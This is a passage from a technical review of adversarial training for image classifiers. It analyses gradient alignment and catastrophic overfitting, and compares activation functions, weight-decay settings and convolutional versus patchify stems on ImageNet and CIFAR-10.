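In a ReLU network, neurons that switch on or off reduce the alignment between the gradients before and after a perturbation. Suppose neurons A and B have pre-activations of −0.05 and +0.05 and affect the loss equally, through orthogonal weight vectors of equal length. If a perturbation swaps the two pre-activations, the ReLU gradient changes from B's weight vector to A's, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0. With Softplus, A's slope rises from 0.38 to 0.62 while B's falls from 0.62 to 0.38, and the cosine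 is 0.89.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this switching in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which they trained on CIFAR-10 using the fast gradient sign method at 10/255. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies noise. Most of its outputs on an unmodified image were below zero, but slight random noise pushed nearly half of them above zero. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

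ResNet-18 behaved similarly at 8/255, although attempts to trace the problem to particular filters failed. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, a pattern called catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested Wong and colleagues' explanation of the random start by forcing every perturbation from a ten-step attack to a corner of the budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% without the restriction, so covering the inside of the budget was not essential. They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. Shortening the step to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with a random start.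 *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also attributes the benefit of adding image noise to improved local linearity.

More recent work compares the gradients of the inner and outer steps directly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, take the cosine between the gradient that the attack used and the gradient at the finished adversarial image. The second gradient costs almost nothing, because the weight update already computes nearly all of it. For a small step of size s in direction v, they derive

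$$1-\cos \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,\lVert h_{\perp}\rVert^2, \qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. The cosine therefore falls as the loss surface bends more. In a CIFAR-10 run, it began to drop about 50 batches before accuracies under single-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated.

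The activation function enters through H. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give the Hessian of the output as

$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=W_1^{T}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

Here σ'' is the second derivative of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. ReLU's second derivative is 0 everywhere except at an input of 0, where the slope jumps and the second derivative does not exist. Parametric Softplus with α = 10 spreads this change in slope over a range of pre-activations, and its second derivative never exceeds 2.5.

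This suggests that the width of the activation function's bend, relative to how far a perturbation moves the pre-activations, should matter more than smoothness in the strict sense of a continuous slope. With α = 1,000, Parametric Softplus is still smooth, but its slope at −0.05 is about 10⁻²², which is as useless to the attack as ReLU's slope of zero.

Local linearity thus gives a plausible reason why smooth activations strengthen single-step attacks. But it can't be the whole explanation on ImageNet, because catastrophic overfitting does not occur there at the usual budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found none when they trained with the fast gradient sign method at 2/255 and 4/255, and gradient alignment declined only gradually. At 6/255, training collapsed after three epochs with a random start but not without one, the opposite of their CIFAR-10 result. The ReLU baseline of Xie and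 colleagues had not collapsed, since it kept 33.0% accuracy under PGD-200. At 4/255, better gradients can only have made a working attack somewhat stronger, which agrees with the 0.7-point difference Xie and colleagues measured.

### Why the weight update is harder

The larger gain in the backward-pass experiment came from the outer step, where local linearity is less directly relevant. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why weight gradients change less smoothly in adversarial training. A slight change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the worst one, which makes the gradient jump even if the network itself is smooth.

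They illustrate this with one weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + e^{θx}). With a budget of 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative. The gradient just above θ = 0 is therefore 0.8, and just below it is 0.2. Without a perturbation it would be 0.5 on both sides. For smooth networks in general, they prove that the gradients at two settings of the weights satisfy

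$$\lVert\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\rVert \le L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + 2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_{θθ} and L_{θx} limit how fast the weight gradient can change with the weights and with the image, respectively. In the bound on how much the gradient differs between two settings of the weights, the L_{θθ} term vanishes as the settings approach each other, but the L_{θx} term remains and grows with the perturbation budget. In experiments on CIFAR-10, larger budgets also left larger weight gradients at the end of training and led to sharper minima, where the loss rises more steeply around the final weights.

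The theorem supports the claim that adversarial training makes gradient problems worse. It gives less support to the claim that ReLU is to blame, because the gradient in the example jumps even without ReLU. A smooth activation can remove the jumps that ReLU adds, but not those caused by a change in the worst-case perturbation.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, connect the activation function more directly to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden weight w is

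$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}=\big(u\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,u\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

where x is the weight's input, z the neuron's pre-activation, u its outgoing weight, f the network's output and y the target. The activation's second derivative appears multiplied by the prediction error, f − y. Errors stay larger in adversarial training (the ResNet-50 training losses above were 2.71 and 1.22), so the activation's curvature should have more influence there. This is perhaps the neatest theoretical reason for a difference between the two kinds of training. But Yu and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss surface only in networks with ordinary training, so the comparison itself still needs testing.

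Reviving dead neurons is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain in the outer step. A ReLU neuron that is off for every training image gets no gradient, so its incoming weights cannot recover. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues note that adversarial training favours such neurons, because a neuron that is always off passes on no perturbation. A Softplus slope could revive those whose inputs are not too far below zero. However, Xie and colleagues also obtained a large gain from a smooth function that cannot revive dead neurons because, like ReLU, it is completely flat for negative inputs.

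### Results with stronger training attacks

The backward-pass experiment used one network, one recipe and a single-step attack. If the interpretation of its results is right, training with a multi-step attack should remove most of the benefit in the inner step, because the extra steps correct a misleading first gradient. The larger benefit in the outer step should remain.

Results from CIFAR-10 do not clearly show this. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with ten attack steps and found that ReLU's best checkpoint was slightly more robust than that of SiLU, a popular smooth function. SiLU did reduce robust overfitting, but so did a non-smooth variant of ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs, so they attributed the effect to low curvature instead of smoothness. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues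 also trained with ten steps and found that SiLU worked best, but other smooth functions did not necessarily help. They add that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks with misleading gradients unless special care is taken. This may be why the activation function matters so much in single-step training.

Too little curvature can also reduce robustness. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, and Yu and colleagues both found that some smooth functions with a gentle bend were less robust than ReLU on CIFAR-10, and that sharper versions did better. Activation functions affect more than gradient quality. A network whose activation functions are almost straight has very consistent gradients, but it is close to a linear classifier, which cannot separate the classes well.

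These studies also changed the activation function in the forward pass, so they isolate the effect of gradient quality less well than Xie and colleagues did. They also used small images, and even Xie and colleagues' single-step method gave mixed results on CIFAR-10, where SiLU did worse than ReLU. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues gained nine points by replacing ReLU with GELU, which confirms that the activation function matters in single-step training but not that gradients are the reason. When Xie and colleagues used Parametric Softplus in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 38.7%, so better gradients alone account for about two thirds of its total gain over ReLU. Repeating the backward-pass experiment on ImageNet with several attack steps would show how much of the gain depends on a weak training attack.

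## Choosing the activation function

An activation function acts on one number at a time, so a designer can replace ReLU without changing the rest of the network. This has helped much more consistently on ImageNet than on small images, and part of the difference seems to come from training settings that smooth functions are especially sensitive to.

### Seven functions and their slopes

The table gives each function's output and slope for a pre-activation x, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

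| Function | Output | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if x > 0, 0 if x < 0 |
| Parametric Softplus | (1/α) log(1 + e^(αx)) | s(αx) |
| SiLU | x · s(x) | s(x) + x · s(x) · (1 − s(x)) |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x · φ(x) |
| ELU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise α(eˣ − 1) | 1 if x > 0, αeˣ if x < 0 |
| CELU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise α(e^(x/α) − 1) | 1 if x ≥ 0, otherwise e^(x/α) |
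| SmoothReLU | x − (1/α) log(αx + 1) if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | αx/(1 + αx) if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |

Plain Softplus is Parametric Softplus with α = 1, and SiLU is also called Swish. ReLU's slope is discontinuous at zero. So is ELU's unless α = 1, because it jumps from α to 1 there. The other functions have continuous slopes.

The activation functions differ most for negative inputs. ReLU and SmoothReLU output exactly zero there, and Softplus outputs small positive numbers. SiLU dips to about −0.28 near x = −1.3, then rises back towards zero as x decreases further. GELU has a shallower dip, while ELU and CELU fall steadily towards −α.

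The functions also let different amounts of gradient through. At a pre-activation of −0.05, the slope is 0.38 for Parametric Softplus with α = 10, 0.48 for SiLU, and 0.95 for ELU with α = 1. At −1, the slope is almost zero for Parametric Softplus, 0.07 for SiLU, and 0.37 for ELU.

### ImageNet results

After changing only the backward pass, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with smooth activation functions in both passes, using the same single-step recipe. Under PGD-200 at 4/255, robust accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU, 38.7% with Parametric Softplus, 40.3% with SmoothReLU, 41.1% with ELU and 42.3% with SiLU. Clean accuracy barely changed (68.8% with ReLU and 69.7% with SiLU). ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, reached 39.4% robust accuracy with ReLU in the same set-up, less than ResNet-50 with SiLU.

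Peng and colleagues found a smaller gain. In their ResNet-50, SiLU raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.6% to 34.1%, and GELU raised it to 33.1%. They used the fast single-step recipe of Wong and colleagues, which left their ReLU network with a clean accuracy of only 56%. The size of the gain seems to depend on the recipe, although smooth functions beat ReLU in both studies. SiLU's lead of about one point over GELU is probably real, because it is several times the usual run-to-run spread in this set-up. SiLU still added 3.2 points when Peng and colleagues replaced ReLU last, after changing the depth, the stem and the blocks, so the gain was nearly independent of those changes.

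### Negative inputs and kinks

SiLU, GELU, ELU and Softplus differ from ReLU in that they are smooth and respond to negative inputs. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to separate these two properties. It outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, and smooths only the positive side. It still improved robust accuracy by 7.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.6 points over ReLU, so a large gain doesn't require a response to negative inputs.

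SmoothReLU has a learnable parameter α in each layer. Xie and colleagues started it at 400 because small values weaken the gradient early in training. With α = 1, the slope at x = 1 is only 0.5, and these slopes multiply from layer to layer. At α = 400, the function is nearly identical to ReLU, and its slope is already 0.8 at x = 0.01. If α stayed near 400, a very narrow bend was enough to produce the gain. Perhaps more likely, training lowered α and widened the bend.

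The other control does the reverse, adding a kink to a smooth function. Raising ELU's α above 1 makes its slope jump by α − 1 at zero. CELU equals ELU at α = 1 and has the same lower bound, −α, at every other setting, but its slope is always continuous. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-200.

| α | Jump in ELU's slope | ELU | CELU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 40.8% | 41.2% |
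| 1.4 | 0.4 | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 34.9% | 40.9% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 33.2% | 40.6% |

ELU loses 7.9 points of robust accuracy as a larger α increases the jump in its slope at zero, while CELU, whose slope has no jump, loses at most 0.5. At α = 2, ELU's jump is as large as ReLU's, and its robust accuracy is almost the same as ReLU's 33.0%, though the close match may be a coincidence. ELU and CELU have the same lower limit on their output for any given α, so that limit cannot explain ELU's decline.

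ELU and CELU differ in steepness as well as in the kink. For α above 1, ELU's slope exceeds 1 for inputs between −log α and 0, so it amplifies small changes there, including adversarial ones, while CELU's slope never exceeds 1. The decline could therefore come partly from ELU's steepness. I would put more weight on the SmoothReLU control because its slope never exceeds 1 either.

### Learnable functions and fewer activations

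A designer can also make the function's shape learnable. Peng and colleagues tested three such functions in ResNet-50. PReLU is ReLU with a learnable slope for negative inputs, PSiLU is x · s(αx) with a learnable α, and PSSiLU adds a learnable shift to PSiLU. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-10 at two budgets.

| Function | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
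| ReLU | 56.1% | 30.6% | 12.6% |
| PReLU | 55.8% | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| GELU | 57.5% | 33.1% | 14.8% |
| SiLU | 58.2% | 34.1% | 14.7% |
| PSiLU | 56.4% | 33.8% | 15.4% |
| PSSiLU | 57.4% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

Peng and colleagues concluded that fixed smooth functions are better than learnable ones. Of the two learnable versions of SiLU, PSSiLU is clearly worse than SiLU, but the evidence against PSiLU is mixed. PSiLU's robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower than SiLU's at 4/255, which could be chance, and 0.7 points higher at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower, which is a clearer disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that both learnable versions beat SiLU in a wide ResNet but not in ResNet-18.

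PReLU also has a learnable parameter but keeps ReLU's kink, and it brought no gain. SmoothReLU's gain is therefore unlikely to come from its learnable α.

The number of activations per block is a separate choice from the type of activation. A ResNet-50 block has three convolutions, each with its own ReLU, while a ConvNeXt block has only one activation. Using fewer activations raised ConvNeXt's clean accuracy in ordinary training. Peng and colleagues tried every way of removing one or two of the three ReLUs in ResNet-50's blocks.

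| ReLUs kept | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Second and third | 54.8% | 30.3% |
| First and third | 53.9% | 29.6% |
| First and second | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| Third only | 51.0% | 28.2% |
| Second only | 47.2% | 24.1% |
| First only | 44.2% | 22.2% |

Removing the third ReLU alone lowers robust accuracy by 3.5 points, while removing both of the others lowers it by 2.4. Removing the first barely affects robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Clean accuracy falls in every case, which suggests that the network becomes less expressive, since two convolutions with no activation between them can do little more than one. These results don't show that ConvNeXt needs more activations, because its blocks have a different structure.

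Activations can also come before the convolutions instead of after them. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders on CIFAR-10. Putting activations first helped substantially in blocks with two 3×3 convolutions. In the three-convolution blocks that ResNet-50 uses, it made only a slight difference, mainly in large networks.

### Disagreement on small images

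Smooth activation functions help much less reliably on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single attack step at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, with SmoothReLU in between. But ELU and SiLU were significantly worse than ReLU, even though SiLU was the best function on ImageNet. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so these networks were underfitting. Xie and colleagues suspected that the training settings were the cause and left the search for better ones to later work.

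How well an activation function performs can depend on weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero at every update. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that ELU and CELU did much worse in ResNet-18 with the common weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ than with 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even with the smaller value, they stayed behind ReLU. Accuracy under the PGD-10 attack was 53.6% for ReLU, 54.3% for Softplus, 52.2% for GELU, 52.1% for ELU and 51.4% for CELU.

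Gowal and colleagues found that SiLU, which can output negative numbers, worked best on CIFAR-10. It gained 0.8 points over ReLU, or 1.1 points with 500,000 extra training images. The first gain is over three times the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.23 points that they measured over ten ReLU networks. The ranking of the other functions changed when they added the extra images, and they concluded that ReLU remains a good choice. The SiLU result is evidence against Pang and colleagues' suggestion that networks trained on CIFAR-10 do better with functions that never output negative numbers, which they based on the two best functions in their own tests.

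The gain from a smooth activation function may also depend on network size. Pang and colleagues found that Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.5 points in a 34-layer wide ResNet, and by 0.4 points when they doubled the width. They inferred that smooth functions help most when a network is too small for its task. That would fit the gain seen with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, though the gain persists in much larger ImageNet networks.

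Huang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison on small images. They chose a separate weight decay for each of ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU, then compared the functions across a range of network sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained with TRADES, which adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. The smooth functions mostly failed to beat ReLU when training lasted 100 epochs. When they trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with larger batches and weight averaging, the smooth functions beat ReLU, and SiLU did best.

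*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in ResNet-18, including SiLU, GELU, Softplus and CELU, and also found ReLU the best choice for both clean and robust accuracy. If all eleven networks used the same weight decay, functions such as CELU would have been at a disadvantage, given what Pang and colleagues found.

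### Why weight decay affects smooth functions more

Huang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions work well only if weight decay excludes certain batch normalisation parameters. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies it by a learnable gain and adds a learnable offset. Many training programs apply weight decay to the gain and offset along with all the other weights.

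Applying weight decay to γ, the scale parameter of batch normalisation, would probably hurt SiLU more than ReLU because SiLU's shape depends on the scale of its inputs. In a standard ResNet block, most activations come directly after batch normalisation, so γ sets that scale. ReLU has the same shape at every scale. It turns inputs of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, and inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 into 0.1 and 0. SiLU turns the first pair into 0.73 and −0.27, but it turns the second into 0.053 and −0.048, which is about half of each input. If weight decay shrinks γ, SiLU therefore becomes almost linear, and the network loses much of its ability to separate the classes. This could explain the high training error that Xie and colleagues saw with SiLU on CIFAR-10, although nobody has shown that it was the cause.

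Peng and colleagues think these parameters should be exempt in any case, and they too found smooth functions beneficial. Xie and colleagues used a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ on ImageNet, a fifth of the common CIFAR-10 value, which would have shrunk the gains less. This may explain part of the difference between the datasets. The number of attack steps may also contribute, since Pang, Gowal, Huang and their colleagues all trained with seven or more steps, while the ImageNet comparisons used one.

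### Curvature

Smooth activation functions differ in how sharply they bend. Yu and colleagues measure a function's sharpest bend by the largest absolute value of its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes.

With s as the logistic function, the second derivative of Parametric Softplus is α · s(αx) · (1 − s(αx)), which peaks at α/4 when x = 0. SiLU and GELU both have the form x · g(x), so their second derivative is 2g′(x) + x · g″(x), which peaks at 2g′(0) when x = 0. For SiLU, g is the logistic function, whose slope at zero is 1/4, so the peak is 0.5. For GELU, g is the normal distribution function, whose slope at zero is 0.399, so the peak is 0.80. Just below zero, the second derivative of ELU with α = 1 approaches 1, and that of CELU approaches 1/α. The second derivative of SmoothReLU reaches α just above zero, and α is 400 at the start of training.

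Building on an earlier paper, *RCR-AF* (2025), Yu and colleagues varied the sharpness of three related families of activation functions. The first is Parametric Softplus, the second is x · s(αx), where s is the sigmoid (this is SiLU when α = 1), and the third is x times the slope of the second. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole number α from 1 to 50 in each family. The three curves of robust accuracy look different when plotted against α, but they nearly coincide when plotted against the activation function's largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy peaks when this value is between 4 and 10. The same range was best in a wider network, on CIFAR-100, and with two other training methods.

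The table shows their results under AutoAttack at 8/255 beside the ImageNet results under PGD-200 at 4/255. Only the rankings can be compared between columns, not the values.

| Function | Largest second derivative | CIFAR-10 (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet (Xie and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 48.1% | 42.3% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.7% | – |
| ELU, α = 1 | 1 | 43.1% | 41.1% |
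| Parametric Softplus, α = 10 | 2.5 | – | 38.7% |
| x · s(14x) | 7 | 54.8% | – |
| ReLU | unbounded | 51.4% | 33.0% |

On CIFAR-10, raising SiLU's curvature from 0.5 to 7 gained 6.7 points. On ImageNet, robust accuracy instead falls as curvature rises from SiLU (0.5) to ELU (1) to Parametric Softplus (2.5), even though Yu and colleagues found that sharper is better below 4. These functions also differ in shape, so plain Softplus offers a closer comparison, with the same shape as Parametric Softplus and a tenth of the curvature. Xie and colleagues report that every smooth function they tried, including plain Softplus, gained at least as much as Parametric Softplus. SmoothReLU beat Parametric Softplus by 1.6 points, which breaks the ImageNet pattern if its α stayed anywhere near 400, because it would then be much sharper.

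Curvature doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results either. ELU bends more sharply than SiLU or GELU but scored far lower than both.

Singla and colleagues found that low curvature reduced robust overfitting and prevented double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. This is compatible with the finding of Yu and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because a nearly linear network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy by doing poorly on both sets. The results of Yu and colleagues are more directly relevant to robust accuracy on test images, while those of Singla and colleagues matter more when training runs long enough to overfit.

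Neither study explains why gentle functions did best on ImageNet. One possible reason is that single-step training benefits from local linearity. But gentler functions didn't consistently do better in Xie and colleagues' single-step training on CIFAR-10, where SiLU did worse than ReLU and the sharper GELU did better.

The effective curvature of an activation function also depends on the layers around it. The function x · s(αx) equals SiLU(αx)/α, so a network with ordinary SiLU can compute the same function as one with a sharper version if the gain and offset of batch normalisation are multiplied by α and the next layer's weights are divided by α. α therefore changes where training starts and how weight decay acts, but not what the network can represent. This also helps to explain why CELU's α made so little difference, because CELU's curve at any α is the α = 1 curve scaled equally in both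 directions. If weight decay was shrinking the gains in the CIFAR-10 networks, a sharper function would have compensated for it, and the best range of α might move once the gains are exempt from weight decay. Repeating the sweep with the gains exempt would test this.

Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so the limits of 4 and 10 are approximate, although a pattern across 150 networks is unlikely to be chance. They compared the best of many sharpness settings with untuned standard functions, which inflates their 3.1-point lead over GELU. All their images were 32×32 pixels. They explain the pattern by arguing that the loss surface is flattest when the activation function's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10, but they measured the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights only in networks trained without adversarial examples. Rescaling the weights can also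 change this measure without changing what the network computes.

### What to pick and what to tune with it

For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, SiLU is the best-supported choice, and GELU is a reasonable second. There is little evidence for switching ConvNeXt and ViT from GELU to SiLU, because SiLU's one-point advantage comes only from ResNet-50. Learnable versions add a parameter without a consistent benefit. ResNet blocks should keep all three activations.

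Many programs apply weight decay to the gains and offsets of the normalisation layers by default, so this is the first setting to check, and exempting them is easy. It may matter less in ConvNeXt and ViT, where GELU follows a linear layer instead of the normalisation layer, so the linear layer's weights also control the scale of GELU's inputs.

Weight decay is the next thing to tune, separately for each activation function. Huang and colleagues tried 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the results of Pang and colleagues suggest going down to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for ELU and CELU. Weight decay can affect accuracy more than the choice of activation function does. In Pang and colleagues' 34-layer network, raising weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ with ReLU increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%, while switching to Softplus added 0.5 points. On a new dataset, especially one with small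 images, a ReLU network with its own tuned weight decay is a necessary baseline.

Someone with computation to spare could try x · s(αx) on ImageNet with a fixed α between 8 and 20, which puts the largest second derivative between 4 and 10. Existing ImageNet results give little reason to expect an improvement, but they don't include a fixed function whose largest second derivative is in that range.

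## Choosing the stem: patches or convolutions

The stem turns a photograph into the first grid of vectors, which is all the rest of the network works with. A patchify stem shrinks the image in one step, while a convolutional stem shrinks it in several steps with overlapping windows. Switching from patches to convolutions adds less than a tenth to the computation of a small network. The switch helps small vision transformers against every kind of attack tested, but for ConvNeXt nearly all the benefit is against attacks in norms not used in training.

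### Five stems, layer by layer

The default stem of a ViT uses a linear layer to map the 768 numbers in each 16×16-pixel square (16 × 16 × 3 colours) to one token. Programs implement this as a 16×16 convolution with a stride of 16, so no pixel contributes to more than one token. ConvNeXt's default stem does the same with 4×4 squares of 48 numbers each, then applies layer normalisation.

The convolutional stem for transformers has four 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2, each followed by layer normalisation and GELU. Each convolution halves the grid's sides, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. In ViT-S, the number of channels doubles from 48 to 96, 192 and 384. Tete Xiao and colleagues proposed this design in 2021 for ordinary training, which it made more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. Singh and colleagues adopted it for adversarial training. They also designed a shorter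 stem for ConvNeXt, with two 3×3 convolutions of stride 2, because ConvNeXt needs a 56×56 grid.

ResNet's stem is also convolutional, but it has a single 7×7 convolution followed by 3×3 max-pooling, each with a stride of 2.

The table shows how large a region of the image influences each position in the stem's output, and how much the regions of two neighbouring positions overlap.

| Stem | Output grid | Region (pixels) | Overlap (pixels) |
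| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, patchify | 14×14 | 16×16 | 0 |
| ViT, four convolutions | 14×14 | 31×31 | 15 |
| ConvNeXt, patchify | 56×56 | 4×4 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, two convolutions | 56×56 | 7×7 | 3 |
| ResNet, convolution and max-pooling | 56×56 | 11×11 | 7 |

In ConvNeXt-T, the patchify stem has 4 × 4 × 3 × 96 = 4,608 weights. If the first convolution of the alternative stem outputs 48 channels, the two layers have 3 × 3 × 3 × 48 = 1,296 and 3 × 3 × 48 × 96 = 41,472 weights. This makes the stem about nine times as large but adds only 0.1% to the network's 28.6 million parameters. Computation grows more, because the first convolution applies its weights at 112×112 positions and the second at 56×56. Together they need about 146 million operations, compared with 14 million for the patchify stem. The difference of 0.13 billion matches the increase that Singh and colleagues report for the whole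 network, from 4.47 to 4.60 billion operations (2.9%).

The convolutional stem increases ViT-S's computation by 8% and its parameters by 0.73 million (3.3%), compared with increases of only 2.0% and 0.6% for ViT-B. Four convolutions alone would add only about 0.58 million parameters to ViT-S. A final 1×1 convolution from 384 channels to 384 would account for the rest, so the network probably has one.

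### Small networks under four recipes

Singh and colleagues trained three small networks with each kind of stem, using two attack steps at 4/255, and tested them with AutoAttack. In the basic setting (random initial weights, light augmentation and 50 epochs), the convolutional stem raised ViT-S's accuracy from 31.8% to 34.4%. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy rose only from 37.1% to 37.6%, which could be chance. But its accuracy on ℓ2 perturbations rose from 28.9% to 40.2%, and on ℓ1 perturbations from 8.8% to 18.6%, although training had used neither.

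The next table shows the gain from the convolutional stem, in percentage points, under the four earlier recipes. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the layout of a ViT but with convolutions instead of attention, uses the same four-layer stem as ViT-S.

| Training recipe | ViT-S ℓ∞ | ViT-S ℓ2 | ConvNeXt-T ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T ℓ2 | Isotropic ℓ∞ | Isotropic ℓ2 |
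| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 2.6 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 5.2 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Add heavy augmentation | 4.8 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 4.1 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 12.6 |

With the full recipe, the convolutional stem raises ViT-S's ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5%. ViT-S with this stem had already reached 44.0% robust accuracy after 50 epochs, so the new stem helped as much as 250 more epochs of adversarial training. ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ gains are each small enough to be chance. All four results are gains, which makes a small real improvement more likely, but the tests used the same 5,000 images, so they aren't independent.

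Starting from an ordinarily trained network with light augmentation, ConvNeXt-T scored 42.4% on ℓ2 with either stem, which is why the second row shows a zero. Heavy augmentation lowered the patchify version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional version to 47.8%. A patchify stem therefore doesn't prevent robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, but it seems to combine badly with some recipes. Another group's ConvNeXt-T, also with patches, scored 45.3% on ℓ2 in the same comparison after 110 epochs of training with one attack step. Part of the 10-point gain is thus due to the patchify version's poor result under the heavy-augmentation recipe.

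### Larger networks

Singh and colleagues trained four larger networks for 50 epochs, starting from ordinarily trained weights and using heavy augmentation. Each cell shows robust accuracy with the patchify stem first and the convolutional stem second.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-M | 39 million | 47.2% → 48.8% | 49.0% → 50.6% | 29.2% → 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 50.0% → 52.6% | 52.1% → 54.4% | 33.1% → 31.2% |
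| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 52.3% → 52.4% | 43.8% → 50.9% | 19.5% → 25.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 54.3% → 54.4% | 48.5% → 50.1% | 23.7% → 24.8% |

ConvNeXt-B improves on ℓ∞ by only two images out of 5,000. It also gains much less on the unseen norms than ConvNeXt-S, even though Singh and colleagues gave its stem a third convolution. With only two convolutions in the stem, it scored 54.2% on ℓ∞ and 48.9% on ℓ2.

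The transformers still gain on ℓ∞ but lose on ℓ1. ViT-B's loss of 1.9 points is probably real, while ViT-M's loss of 1.1 points could be chance. Their gains on ℓ2 are far below the 9.8 points that ViT-S gained under the same recipe. Size may not be the only reason, because the models were pre-trained with different recipes. ViT-M's used only three kinds of augmentation, whereas the others used heavy augmentation. With patches, ViT-M also scored about 12 points higher than ViT-S on ℓ2, so a new stem had less to improve.

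Singh and colleagues did not train a ConvNeXt-B with a patchify stem for longer than 50 epochs. The nearest comparison is with Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, which has a patchify stem and was trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. It scored 44.7% on ℓ2 and 21.2% on ℓ1, which is 4.7 and 2.4 points below Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained for 250 epochs with three steps. On ℓ∞, the two models differ by only 0.5 points. The training recipes differ, but the stem again seems to matter mainly for the norms not used in training.

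### Extra training before the comparison

Except in the basic setting, these comparisons weren't quite equal. Public libraries had weights from ordinary training for the patchify networks but not for the versions with a convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues therefore copied the public weights into all the layers after the stem, gave the stem random weights, and trained the whole network on unmodified photographs before starting adversarial training. This gave the small convolutional-stem networks 100 extra epochs of training and the larger ones 50.

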